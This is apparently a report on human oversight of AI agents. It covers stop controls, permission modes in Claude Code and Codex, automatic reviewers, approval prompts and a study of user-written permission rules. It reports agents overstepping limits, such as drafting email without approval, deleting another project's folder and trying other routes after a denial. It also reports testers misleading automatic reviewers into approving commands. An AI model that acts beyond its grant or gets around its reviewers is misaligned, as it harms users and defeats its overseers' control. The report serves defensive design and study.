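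Public documents in general reveal more about what agents can do than about how people can stop or correct them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 46 research papers and 17 other public sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. The audit counted how many described each function clearly:

| Function | Sources describing it clearly, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 |
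| Traces for monitoring | 37 |
| Where checkpoints come | 6 |
| Independence of whatever checks the result | 4 |
| Recovery after a wrong action | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

The researchers chose sources with plenty of detail about how agents run, so a wider sample might well have done worse. However, most of the sources were research papers, whose authors often had no customers and little reason to describe a complaints procedure. The *AI Agent Index* gives a better picture of commercial products.

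### What the AI Agent Index found

Staufer and colleagues selected 30 agents from 95 candidates. Each was publicly available, could handle general tasks and had either a large audience or a significant developer. Twelve were chat applications, 13 were enterprise platforms and five were browser agents. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using public information up to 31 December 2025, and a second person reviewed every entry. The developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only 23% responded, and only four agents received substantive comments. The researchers tried some products' interfaces but did not test how the agents behaved.

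The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields, eight for each agent. The share of safety fields without information was highest for enterprise platforms (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat applications (44%). Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields. Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in one.

Four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The paper's case study of ChatGPT Agent counts only two, so what qualifies as an agent's own card seems to be partly a matter of judgement. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because a model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous with a payment tool. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page reports that 13 of the 30 agents had what the researchers regard as frontier levels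 of autonomy, and that only those four with their own cards disclosed any safety evaluations of the agent itself.

The researchers found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx or n8n, all of which could act autonomously. On some enterprise platforms, the only documented option was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A clerk who suspected one agent of making a wrong payment might hesitate to use a control that would also stop everyone else's agents.

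Enterprise agents had more autonomy once deployed than during design. While someone builds an agent in a visual editor, choosing its triggers and actions, it operates at level 1 or 2 on the user-role scale. Once deployed, it can start whenever an email arrives or a database changes, and it often runs at levels 3 to 5 with nobody involved. The researchers found this pattern in six products, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise.

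In the case study of HubSpot Breeze, actions require approval by default when a user sets them up, but an agent that starts automatically can run in the background without approval. The person who built the agent may remember approving each step, and a colleague who takes over its supervision may know only the default, so either could wrongly believe that the agent still needs approval. A company should therefore write the authority record from the deployed settings, after the triggers are active.

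An empty field in the index does not prove that a control is missing. The researchers wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they had confirmed that something was absent. A vendor might describe its stop controls only in documents for paying customers. A documented stop button may also fail when someone needs it, and the researchers did not test any. The counts describe products as they were at the end of 2025, and agents change quickly. Of the 30 agents, 24 had been released or had received a major update to their agent features in the previous two years.

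Unlike the researchers, a company that uses an agent can ask the vendor for private documentation and test the controls on its own installation. Its authority record should still keep their distinction between "no upper limit", which means that somebody has checked and found none, and "not checked", which means that the owner still needs to check.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act contains binding duties to inform people who oversee AI systems, but these duties cover only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and they do not apply yet. Article 13 requires the provider (usually the company that developed the system) to give the deployer (the organisation that uses it) clear instructions. These must cover the system's intended purpose, its capabilities and limitations, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, the measures for human oversight, and any changes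 to the system that the provider planned in advance.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it, such as the clerk, can understand its relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. How much of this a system needs depends on the circumstances. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

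These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. The European Union has since postponed them through an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 13 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
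| Systems that are, or are safety components of, regulated products listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before its application date will generally be covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The amendment names agentic AI in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but this list does not make every agent high-risk.

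Annex III does not list paying supplier invoices, so Articles 13 and 14 would probably never cover the invoice agent. They could cover an agent that used the same model and similar tools to screen job applicants. Even then, the provider's instructions could describe the available approval settings but not the limit that one finance manager chose, so the deployer would still need its own record of that decision.

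### Official advice and voluntary standards

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is guidance, with no legal penalty for ignoring it. One section covers how to define an agent's limits and permissions. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) first released the framework in January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA added best practices and case studies on 20 May, on topics including third-party agents and people's tendency to trust automation too much.

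The framework addresses operators' knowledge more directly than the AI Act does. According to *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a summary of the January version by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, users should as a baseline know the agent's range of actions, its access to data and their own responsibilities. The clerk would need to know that the agent can pay invoices, which files it reads and which payments to check. A company could meet this baseline without telling the clerk that a limit had changed yesterday, or when the agent's authority would end.

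Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework also advises checkpoints for human approval, especially before irreversible actions such as payments. Under a strict reading, the invoice agent should ask before every payment. If the company lets it make payments up to €2,000 without asking, the authority record is a good place to explain why the company accepts that risk.

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is also advisory, and carries a disclaimer that it is not legal advice. It is more cautious than Singapore's framework, recommending that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and require human approval before high-impact actions. It also recommends that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Here "operators" means the organisations that run agents, so a recommendation to them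 may fall to the finance manager or the IT department rather than the clerk. Most of the guidance concerns security controls, with less on what the supervising person should know.

IEEE 7001 is a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, published in 2021 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It has a separate scale for each group, including users, bystanders, safety certifiers and accident investigators. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. The organisation that specifies or assesses a system decides which level it needs for each group, though a contract or a regulator could make a particular level compulsory.

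For users, the lower levels call for written information and then interactive training. At level 3, users can ask the system to explain what it has just done, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 adds continuous explanation that adapts to the user.

Level 4 comes closest to what the clerk needs because it would let the clerk ask what would happen to an €1,800 invoice from a new supplier. The standard predates today's language-model agents, and a model could give a fluent but wrong answer to that question. Software could instead look up the answer in the authority record and the live settings.

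## Showing the current permission mode while the agent works

An authority record may stay the same for months, but an agent's permission mode can change several times in an afternoon. If somebody switches the invoice agent from "You approve each payment" to "Agent pays alone up to €2,000", the clerk needs to know before the next payment. That requires a live display, which should do five things:

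- State the mode in force, in words that predict what will happen to the next action. The formal test for ambiguous labels can check the wording in advance.
- Announce every change of mode, with its time and cause.
- Show who or what decides each action: a person, a fixed rule or an automatic reviewer.
- Include sub-agents and background work, which can continue after the operator closes the window.
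- Confirm that a stop or withdrawal took effect, and list anything it came too late to prevent.

Pilots in the Boeing 747-400 study often missed highlighted mode changes, so a notice should stay on the screen until the operator has dealt with it.

### Claude Code's six modes

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes for Claude Code. A status bar shows the current one, and pressing Shift+Tab moves to the next. This is how each mode treated three kinds of action in November 2026:

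| Status bar | Edit a project file | Delete a project file | Send data over the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual mode on | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Accept edits on | Runs | Runs | Asks |
| Plan mode on | Waits until the user approves a plan | Reviewer decides, or asks | Reviewer decides, or asks |
| Auto mode on | Runs | Reviewer decides | Reviewer decides |
| Don't ask on | Refuses unless a rule allows it | Refuses unless a rule allows it | Refuses unless a rule allows it |
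| Bypass permissions on | Runs | Runs | Runs |

In Claude Code, standing rules can change what a permission mode allows. A deny rule blocks an action in every mode, and an ask rule produces a prompt even in auto mode. Some files and folders have extra protection. For example, Claude Code normally asks before deleting the user's home directory even when permission checks are off.

Some of the labels are easy to misread. "Accept edits" also lets the agent delete files in the project folder. Manual mode is called `default` in settings files, although Anthropic has since made auto mode the usual starting mode. "Plan mode on" normally means that the software blocks edits until the user approves a plan. But if the user started the terminal session with bypass mode available, any edit the model attempts will run, even though the model is still instructed not to edit.

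The starting mode has changed quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview for one subscription plan. By September 2026 it was the default on several plans, and by late November on all of them, for sessions in a terminal or VS Code. Claude Code shows a notice the first time this default takes effect. Someone who learned the product when it asked before every edit, and then missed the notice, could easily assume it still asks.

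A user can also change the mode while answering a question about something else. Some approval prompts include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves one command and sends later ones to the reviewer. When a plan is ready for approval, Shift+Tab approves it instead of moving to the next mode. These combined controls resemble the altitude selection that also activated OPEN DESCENT before the Bangalore crash, although here the prompt names the new mode.

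The permission mode can also change automatically. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve actions instead. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. A user who thinks they are approving only one action is therefore also handing later decisions back to the reviewer.

Sub-agents follow the same rules as the agent that started them. In auto mode, the reviewer checks a sub-agent's task before it starts, its actions while it works, and its final report. If the reviewer flags the report, the main agent still receives it, with a security warning at the top. The operator's display should show that warning too, since the main agent might act on the report anyway.

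### Codex's three modes

OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, describes three modes for Codex and the ChatGPT desktop app as of September 2026. All three let the agent edit files and run routine commands in its workspace, which is normally the current project folder and some temporary folders. They differ when the agent needs to go further:

| Mode | Use the internet or edit files outside the workspace |
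|---|---|
| Ask for approval | Asks the user |
| Approve for me | Automatic reviewer decides |
| Full access | Runs |

OpenAI also documents a read-only setting, in which Codex can read files but has to ask before editing anything, running commands or using the network.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes moving approval decisions from the user to the automatic reviewer as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox stays the same, so a display that showed only which files and sites Codex could reach without approval would look identical in "Ask for approval" and "Approve for me", even though a person sees the requests only in the first mode.

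The reviewer mode is called "Approve for me" in the menu and "Auto-review" in the settings. Enabling it in the settings adds it to the menu but does not select it or change existing chats. A user who has just enabled it could therefore think the reviewer is already working.

Codex shows more about individual decisions. In the app, each automatic review appears as an item with a status of Reviewing, Approved, Denied, Aborted or Timed out. The item may also show a risk level and an assessment of whether the user authorised the action. An operator can therefore see that the automatic reviewer made the decision, rather than a fixed rule or a person.

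Codex handles repeated denials differently from Claude Code. After three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex shows a warning and interrupts its current work. A person who supervises both products could wait for an approval prompt that Codex doesn't show.

### From a user's choice to an enforced rule

These two products are part of a wider range of designs. Michael and Roesner searched the literature between April and early June 2026, found 30 candidate proposals and dropped nine that were outside their scope. Of the 21 they reviewed, eight had passed peer review, 12 were preprints and one was an open-source program without a paper.

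Their taxonomy has three stages: a user specifies a permission, the system derives an internal policy from it, and something enforces that policy. The numbers below are counts of proposals, some of which use more than one approach.

| Stage | Approaches |
|---|---|
| Specification by the user | None (5); ordinary language (6); security labels (3); a fixed list of choices (5); structured rules (2); any program the user writes (1) |
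| Derivation of the policy | None (1); a model predicts it from context (7); a model translates the user's words (4); fixed software translates the choice (2); the system uses the choice exactly (9) |
| Enforcement | The agent's own compliance (1); outside tools (1); a model judges each action (3); code that a model writes (4); software without AI (12); the user decides each time (3) |

A model may mistranslate the user's words, which is another reason for a display to show the enforced rule. The software also needs the right information to enforce a rule. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a check can express only requirements about things it can observe. If the payment service never receives invoice numbers, it cannot enforce a total per invoice, even if the manager clearly asks for one.

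Michael and Roesner found three recurring aims in the proposals. Twelve were designed to reduce the user's effort, eleven gave their policies a formal basis, and twelve enforced them deterministically, so the same action under the same policy always gets the same result. No proposal achieved all three. Five combined low effort with deterministic enforcement, which suggests that reducing users' effort doesn't require a model to make every decision.

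Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Another two updated their policies from the user's approvals but gave the user no way to undo an update. With such a system, the clerk could approve one unusual payment and then be unable to stop the system from treating it as a precedent.

### What happened when researchers tried the settings

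Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. They used new accounts and clean environments. Where a product allowed it, they granted access to a test Gmail account or a local folder, asked for tasks under each setting, then withdrew access and tried again. Because the products were closed, they could observe the settings and the results but not most of the software between them.

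The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". When email drafts were set to "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created one without asking. The browser's log marked the request as not requiring approval. The researchers concluded that a model had approved the request, and reproduced the result at least three times in June and July. They found no way to turn off this behavior without removing access to the tool, and reported the problem to Anthropic on 2 July.

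By late November, Anthropic had documented how such approvals depended on a second setting. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, which notes that permissions work the same way in chat, gives these combinations:

| Setting for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs, usually without automated review | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks | Runs unless the automated check flags it | Runs |
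| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Blocked | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Users can now choose Manual mode or the new "Always ask" setting, which Anthropic was still rolling out. But "Needs approval" can still mean that the user isn't asked, so a display has to combine that label with the mode to predict what will happen. "Always ask" covers only one tool, and another tool may reach the same information. Choosing "Always allow" in a chat or on a phone also overrides "Always ask", so a user on another device may wrongly believe it still applies.

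Once a Claude Cowork session had permission to read or delete files in a folder, the researchers found no way to withdraw it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened. The researchers could remove the access only by uninstalling the app or through the operating system, where that was possible.

Cowork has since moved its sessions to Anthropic's servers and reaches local files through the desktop app. The November guide explains how to delete a whole task but describes no way to revoke its access to one folder. Closing the desktop app only interrupts access to local files, and the task's other work can continue on the server.

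In chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval before every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers could not approve actions in advance. In agent mode, it controlled a remote browser that had no permission settings. It could open Gmail there without asking, although it needed permission to access Gmail in chat mode.

Chat mode now has four permission settings for connected apps, ranging from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", according to the September version of OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. The guide describes no equivalent for the remote browser. A user who sets the Gmail app to "Always ask" could wrongly think that the setting also protects the mailbox when the agent opens it in the browser.

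Automatic review in Codex was opt-in, and users could turn it off at any time. It applied to every tool in a session, so users could not use it for some tools and review others themselves. By September it was still a separate mode, and in the desktop app users had to enable it before they could select it.

Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang found related problems in *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (2026), a survey of 18 web agents. According to Michael and Roesner, Zhang and Wang distinguish the "interaction-level" authorisation that the user selects on the screen from the "system-level" authorisation that takes effect, which can be broader. Zhang and Wang also found permissions that were too coarse, and options for withdrawing access that were missing or deceptive. The two studies used different samples, so the problem is less likely to be peculiar to one company. Neither study estimates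 how often a given setting fails in everyday use.

### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

When the researchers asked Claude why it had created the draft without approval, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. This may be true, but the browser log was better evidence because it recorded the request that Claude's software sent.

A model often has little information about how the software made a decision. In Claude Code, the reviewer can be a different model from the one doing the work. When the reviewer blocks an action, the working model usually receives the name of a rule but no written explanation, so an operator who asks it for the reviewer's reasons may get a guess.

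Anthropic warns that users cannot switch permission modes by asking Claude in chat. If a user types "go back to manual mode" and the model agrees, the mode does not change, and the status bar continues to show the actual mode.

A user's written request can affect what Claude does without being an enforced rule. If a user writes "don't push", meaning not to send code to a shared repository, the reviewer in auto mode treats this as a reason to block pushes. But the reviewer reads the request from the conversation each time, and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the request. Yue's instruction to OpenClaw probably disappeared this way. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when the user needs a guarantee. A display could list written requests separately from enforced rules and remove each request when it leaves the conversation.

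An agent's interpretation is even less reliable when other agents can influence it. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) tested ways to stop agents from making unauthorised requests after reading messages from other agents. Showing where the messages came from increased violations in that experiment. Combining instructions with trusted help in checking evidence and scope worked better, but the violation rate was still 15%. The paper recommends that the service carrying out an action compare each request with the actual grant, regardless of how the model interpreted the messages.

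The display should read from the software that makes this comparison. The `/permissions` command in Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, lists every permission rule and the settings file it came from. For the invoice agent, the display should get the current mode and limits from the payment service. It should also show when it last received a response, because a display that has lost its connection can still look normal.

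### What automatic reviewers save and what they hide

The best evidence for automatic reviewers comes from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate it with 10,000 actions:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
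| Reviewer refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

If a person had been the reviewer, Codex would have stopped 720 times instead of three. Trębacz and colleagues put the overall reduction in stops at roughly 200-fold.

Frequent interruptions can lead people to remove safeguards. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users switch to full access, and others approve commands they don't understand. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program. One settings file gave permanent approval to a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox or approvals. An automatic reviewer might give these users a check where they currently have none.

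The reviewer also makes mistakes. In tests with synthetic cases, it refused 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers, and 99.3% of three kinds of attack through malicious text. When the tests included more kinds of attack, the refusal rate for attacks fell to 90.2%, though the additional misses were mostly less serious cases. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. These results come from OpenAI, which makes the product, and synthetic cases may be easier or harder than real ones.

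At the 90.3% catch rate, the reviewer would let through about ten of every 100 overeager actions without prompting the operator. An operator who reads "Auto-review on" may also think the reviewer checks every action, but 93% of the actions in the illustration ran in the sandbox without review. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model could cause harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer would not check its actions.

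Approval prompts also let operators see what an agent is doing. Without them, a person may supervise thousands of actions and see only three. A feed of the reviewer's decisions could show some of these actions without stopping the agent. For the invoice agent, the display might show how many payments the reviewer approved today and list five for the clerk to inspect. The clerk would learn what kinds of payment the reviewer approves, but usually only after the money had been sent.

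An automatic reviewer is therefore easiest to justify where a sandbox limits the damage and the user can reverse a mistake. OpenAI does part of this in its own configuration, which turns on automatic review and requires Codex to stay in a sandbox. Anthropic advises users to watch closely, or return to manual approval, when the agent handles money, important files or messages sent in their name. So the clerk should still approve the invoice agent's larger payments. For small payments to known accounts, the choice depends partly on whether the clerk would really examine each request. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares automatic review with human approval directly.

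### Confirming that a stop worked

After pressing "Pause payments", the clerk needs to know whether the payment service has started refusing payments and which payments it had already sent. If the button changed colour as soon as the browser registered the click, it would confirm only that the click was registered.

Changing settings during a session can make the current mode harder to show. If an administrator turns off Claude Code's auto mode, a session already using it now leaves the mode when the new setting arrives and shows the message "auto mode disabled by settings". In earlier versions, the session kept auto mode until it ended, so the mode in use could differ from the settings page for hours.

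If a user switches Claude Code from auto to Manual mode while the reviewer is considering an action, Claude Code discards the reviewer's verdict and asks the user, according to Anthropic. Otherwise, the reviewer's approval could let the action run after the switch.

Some controls stop less than a user might expect. In ChatGPT, changing an app's permission affects when ChatGPT asks for permission but doesn't end its access to the account. OpenAI tells users to disconnect the account to end that access. In Cowork, closing a laptop doesn't stop a task that is running on Anthropic's servers. A display should show what has ended with a label such as "No new payments" or "Account disconnected", because "Stopped" could mean either.

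### A status line for the invoice agent

Suppose the company has chosen the "Automatic reviewer decides" mode for payments of up to €2,000. It has also added a rule that if the reviewer refuses three payments in a row, all payments go to the clerk. Here is an illustrative display just before and after this happens:

```
BEFORE - Tuesday 14:05
Up to €2,000       AUTOMATIC REVIEWER DECIDES
Over €2,000        YOU APPROVE
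Mode set           09:02, by you
Reviewer today     22 approved, 2 refused
Left today         €11,600 of €30,000
Sub-agent          Running; same payment rules apply
Changes to "you"   After 3 refusals in a row
Payment service    Confirmed 14:05:40

AFTER - Tuesday 14:06
CHANGED 14:06:12   ALL PAYMENTS NOW WAIT FOR YOU
Was                Reviewer decided up to €2,000
Cause              Reviewer refused 3 payments in a row
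Waiting for you    3 payments
Already sent       1 payment, €640; cannot recall
Left today         €10,960 of €30,000
Sub-agent          Running; same payment rules apply
Next change        Only if you choose another mode
Payment service    Confirmed 14:06:13
```

The clerk can use the cause to decide what to investigate. After three refusals in a row, the agent may have acted on a fraudulent letter or the reviewer may have a fault, and the clerk can open the three payments to find out. Approving one of them does not restore automatic review, so the clerk can't turn it back on by accident.

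The sub-agent's line has to match its actual permissions. The sub-agent is supposed only to look up suppliers, but if it uses the finance manager's token, the payment service will also accept payments from it. "Cannot pay" would be true only if the company gave the sub-agent a token without the right to make payments.

If the clerk misses this change, some payments will be late. Missing a change in the other direction could be more costly, because payments would go out without the clerk's approval. The payment service could guard against this by holding the first payment after such a change until the clerk confirms the new mode. This would add one prompt per change, and a clerk who was away from the screen would find the payment still waiting.

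## Asking the operator for permission

When the clerk opens one of the three waiting payments, an approval prompt appears with options to allow or deny the payment. The clerk may know nothing about the payment beyond what the prompt contains.

### What a prompt should contain

Here are two illustrative prompts for the same payment:

```
PROMPT A
Allow pay_invoice(supplier=4471, amount=8000, ref="2093")?
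[Allow]   [Always allow]   [Deny]

PROMPT B
Pay €8,000 to Norden Print
Account          Ends in 3308; never used before
What changes     Company balance falls to €53,400
Can be undone    Only if the recipient returns the money
Agent's reason   "Invoice 2093 is due today" (not checked)
Approval covers  This payment, to this account, until 17:00
[Pay €8,000]   [Do not pay this invoice]
```

Prompt A is the raw command. It omits the account number because the payment tool looks that up in the supplier file, so a clerk who clicks "Allow" accepts whatever number the file contains. Prompt B states the consequences, including that the account is new, which gives the clerk a reason to phone the supplier.

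*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompts showed commands instead of their effects on files. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Because the sample consists of incident reports, these counts do not show how often an unclear prompt leads to harm.

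If software cannot work out what a script will do, the permission prompt can list the sandbox's limits and state that the script's exact effects are unknown.

The facts in prompt B should come from the payment request, the bank and the authority record. Only the reason comes from the model, so it needs a label. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its automatic reviewer so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. Including the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. The reviewer in that test was a model, but a fluent reason could also persuade a busy clerk.

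A refusal needs a clear scope too. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents try other routes after a denial. If the clerk's refusal covers only one request, the agent might resubmit the invoice in a different form. The second button in prompt B therefore refuses the invoice itself, and the payment service should reject any later attempt to pay it.

### How one answer becomes a lasting grant

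Prompt B's approval expires the same day, while "Always allow" in prompt A never expires. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to email a financial report. If the user chooses "Always Allow", the agent can later email any attachment to anyone without asking. Some products let users restrict such a rule to one project, but this only limits where the rule applies. A search tool allowed in a sales project may still be able to search the user's whole home directory.

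To measure the problem, Li and colleagues collected 50 work sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. They judged that 291 of the calls went beyond what the developer had approved earlier. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. The researchers then replayed the sessions under different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Calls caught, out of 291 |
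|---|---|
| "Always allow" for a tool or a server | 0 |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 6 |
| ConLeash, the researchers' own system | 278 |

For each approved action, ConLeash records where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action changes. A later call can run without a new prompt only if it stays within the approval on all four. This test favoured ConLeash because the researchers labelled the calls by their own definition of a boundary. Auto mode looks for dangerous actions, and many of the 291 calls may have been harmless.

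Li and colleagues also tested ConLeash with 16 people, 13 of whom said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with ordinary buttons. This is not necessarily less safe, because each ConLeash permission covered less. Earlier approvals also let 41.9% of tool calls run without a new prompt.

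ConLeash cannot express a time limit such as "allow for today", and an approval can become outdated within hours. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* therefore focuses on the moment an action takes effect. If the clerk approves a payment at 10:00 and the supplier's account number changes at 11:00, the payment service should ask for approval again before paying at noon.

Lasting permissions can also be hard to withdraw because they can overlap, like Google's scopes. *AC4A* (2026), a system that lets users grant an agent access to part of a calendar, requires the user to manage these overlaps. A "Remove" button should therefore show what the agent will still be able to do.

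Old permissions can take effect again when a user tries to be more careful. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had created a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Many of these were broad rules for interpreters such as Python. Auto mode ignores such rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Someone who returns to Manual mode for closer control may therefore let Python commands run without review.

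### An experiment with standing rules

An operator can set a standing rule that allows an agent to take a certain kind of action, requires it to ask first, or forbids the action. Such rules could reduce prompts and protect people from their own hasty answers. Ting Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software.

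Each participant supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, calendar entries and travel. The assigned tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the participant's private messages. Everyone saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, but the three groups supervised them differently:

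- *Per-action approval* (34 people): participants allowed or denied every action.
- *Automatic review* (44 people): a model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- *Standing rules* (35 people): participants chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fit none of the categories and ran automatically.

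| Average result | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time deciding, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1. They blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. The time saved compared with per-action approval was not reliable either. Most of the required actions went ahead in all three groups.

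Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The next table tracks the seven overreach actions for all 35 people who set rules.

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

A person had therefore approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. People with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach requests they saw, compared with 40% under per-action approval. Their approval rate was higher for each of the seven actions:

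| Overreach action | Approved under per-action approval | Approved when a standing rule said "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

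These percentages exaggerate the gap, because people who had chosen "never" did not see the requests, and those who did see them were more permissive. But the gap remains when everyone is included. The assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 people with standing rules (54%), including two who had chosen "allow", and for 12 of the 34 people under per-action approval (35%).

The experiment does not show why people approved more under their own rules. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, and relaxed when a prompt appeared. Some acted against preferences they had given in a questionnaire before the simulated day, which asked how an assistant should handle several similar situations. People with standing rules saw 56 overreach requests of kinds for which they had answered "never", and they approved 24 of them.

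Participants often had good reason to choose "ask" when they set their rules. Three of the categories contained both required actions and overreach, and "never" rules blocked 11 required actions. In the private-information category, both actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking any required ones. 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" for that category, but they could not know which actions were coming.

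Participants in all three groups reported high control. The groups did not differ reliably in their ratings of control, effort, uncertainty, understanding or willingness to use the system. Feeling in control of the invoice agent may therefore not mean that a clerk is better protected.

### How far the result extends

The simulated day followed a script and put nobody's money or messages at risk. People might be more careful with a real bank account, or less careful after months of prompts. Yan also judged overreach against the assigned task, so a participant who was glad to buy the $12 insurance still counts as having allowed overreach. The private messages are a clearer example of possible harm.

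The study assigned people to all three groups at random, then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone, so assignment was only partly random. Among the 94 eligible participants from the random stage, standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than per-action approval. The later recruits therefore do not explain the result, though only 16 people in the random stage had standing rules.

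The groups also differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of writing rules from the effect of having only four broad categories. Narrower rules might work better. For example, the invoice agent could follow the rule "Never pay an account added in the past week", and a person could handle the rare urgent exception. The rule "ask about payments to new accounts" would instead leave each decision to a clerk who may be in a hurry.

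Yan suggests showing users examples of the actions that an "ask" rule would send to them for approval. After several similar approvals, the software could also propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient. For reversible actions, it could show a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

### Translating tools into consequences

A rule about "spending money" works only if the software can identify which tools spend money. Yan built a language-model classifier that reads a tool's name, description and input format and assigns labels such as "delete" or "send". Three people labelled 120 tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 to refine the classifier's instructions and the other 100 to test it.

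The classifier's action labels matched the human labels exactly for 69% of the unseen tools. They matched on the main action for 90%, so many of the mismatches involved only secondary effects. Such mismatches can still matter, for example when a tool that mainly edits a file also sends a copy to someone.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each category of action. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the system sent uncertain cases to the user, the misses fell to 11% and the unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. The classifier was confident but wrong about the remaining 11%.

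Yan also ran the classifier ten times on each of ten difficult tools, and its action labels for five of them varied between runs. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. This problem did not affect the experiment's participants, because Yan had checked every action's category beforehand. In everyday use, the classifier's errors would add to the overreach that people approve themselves.

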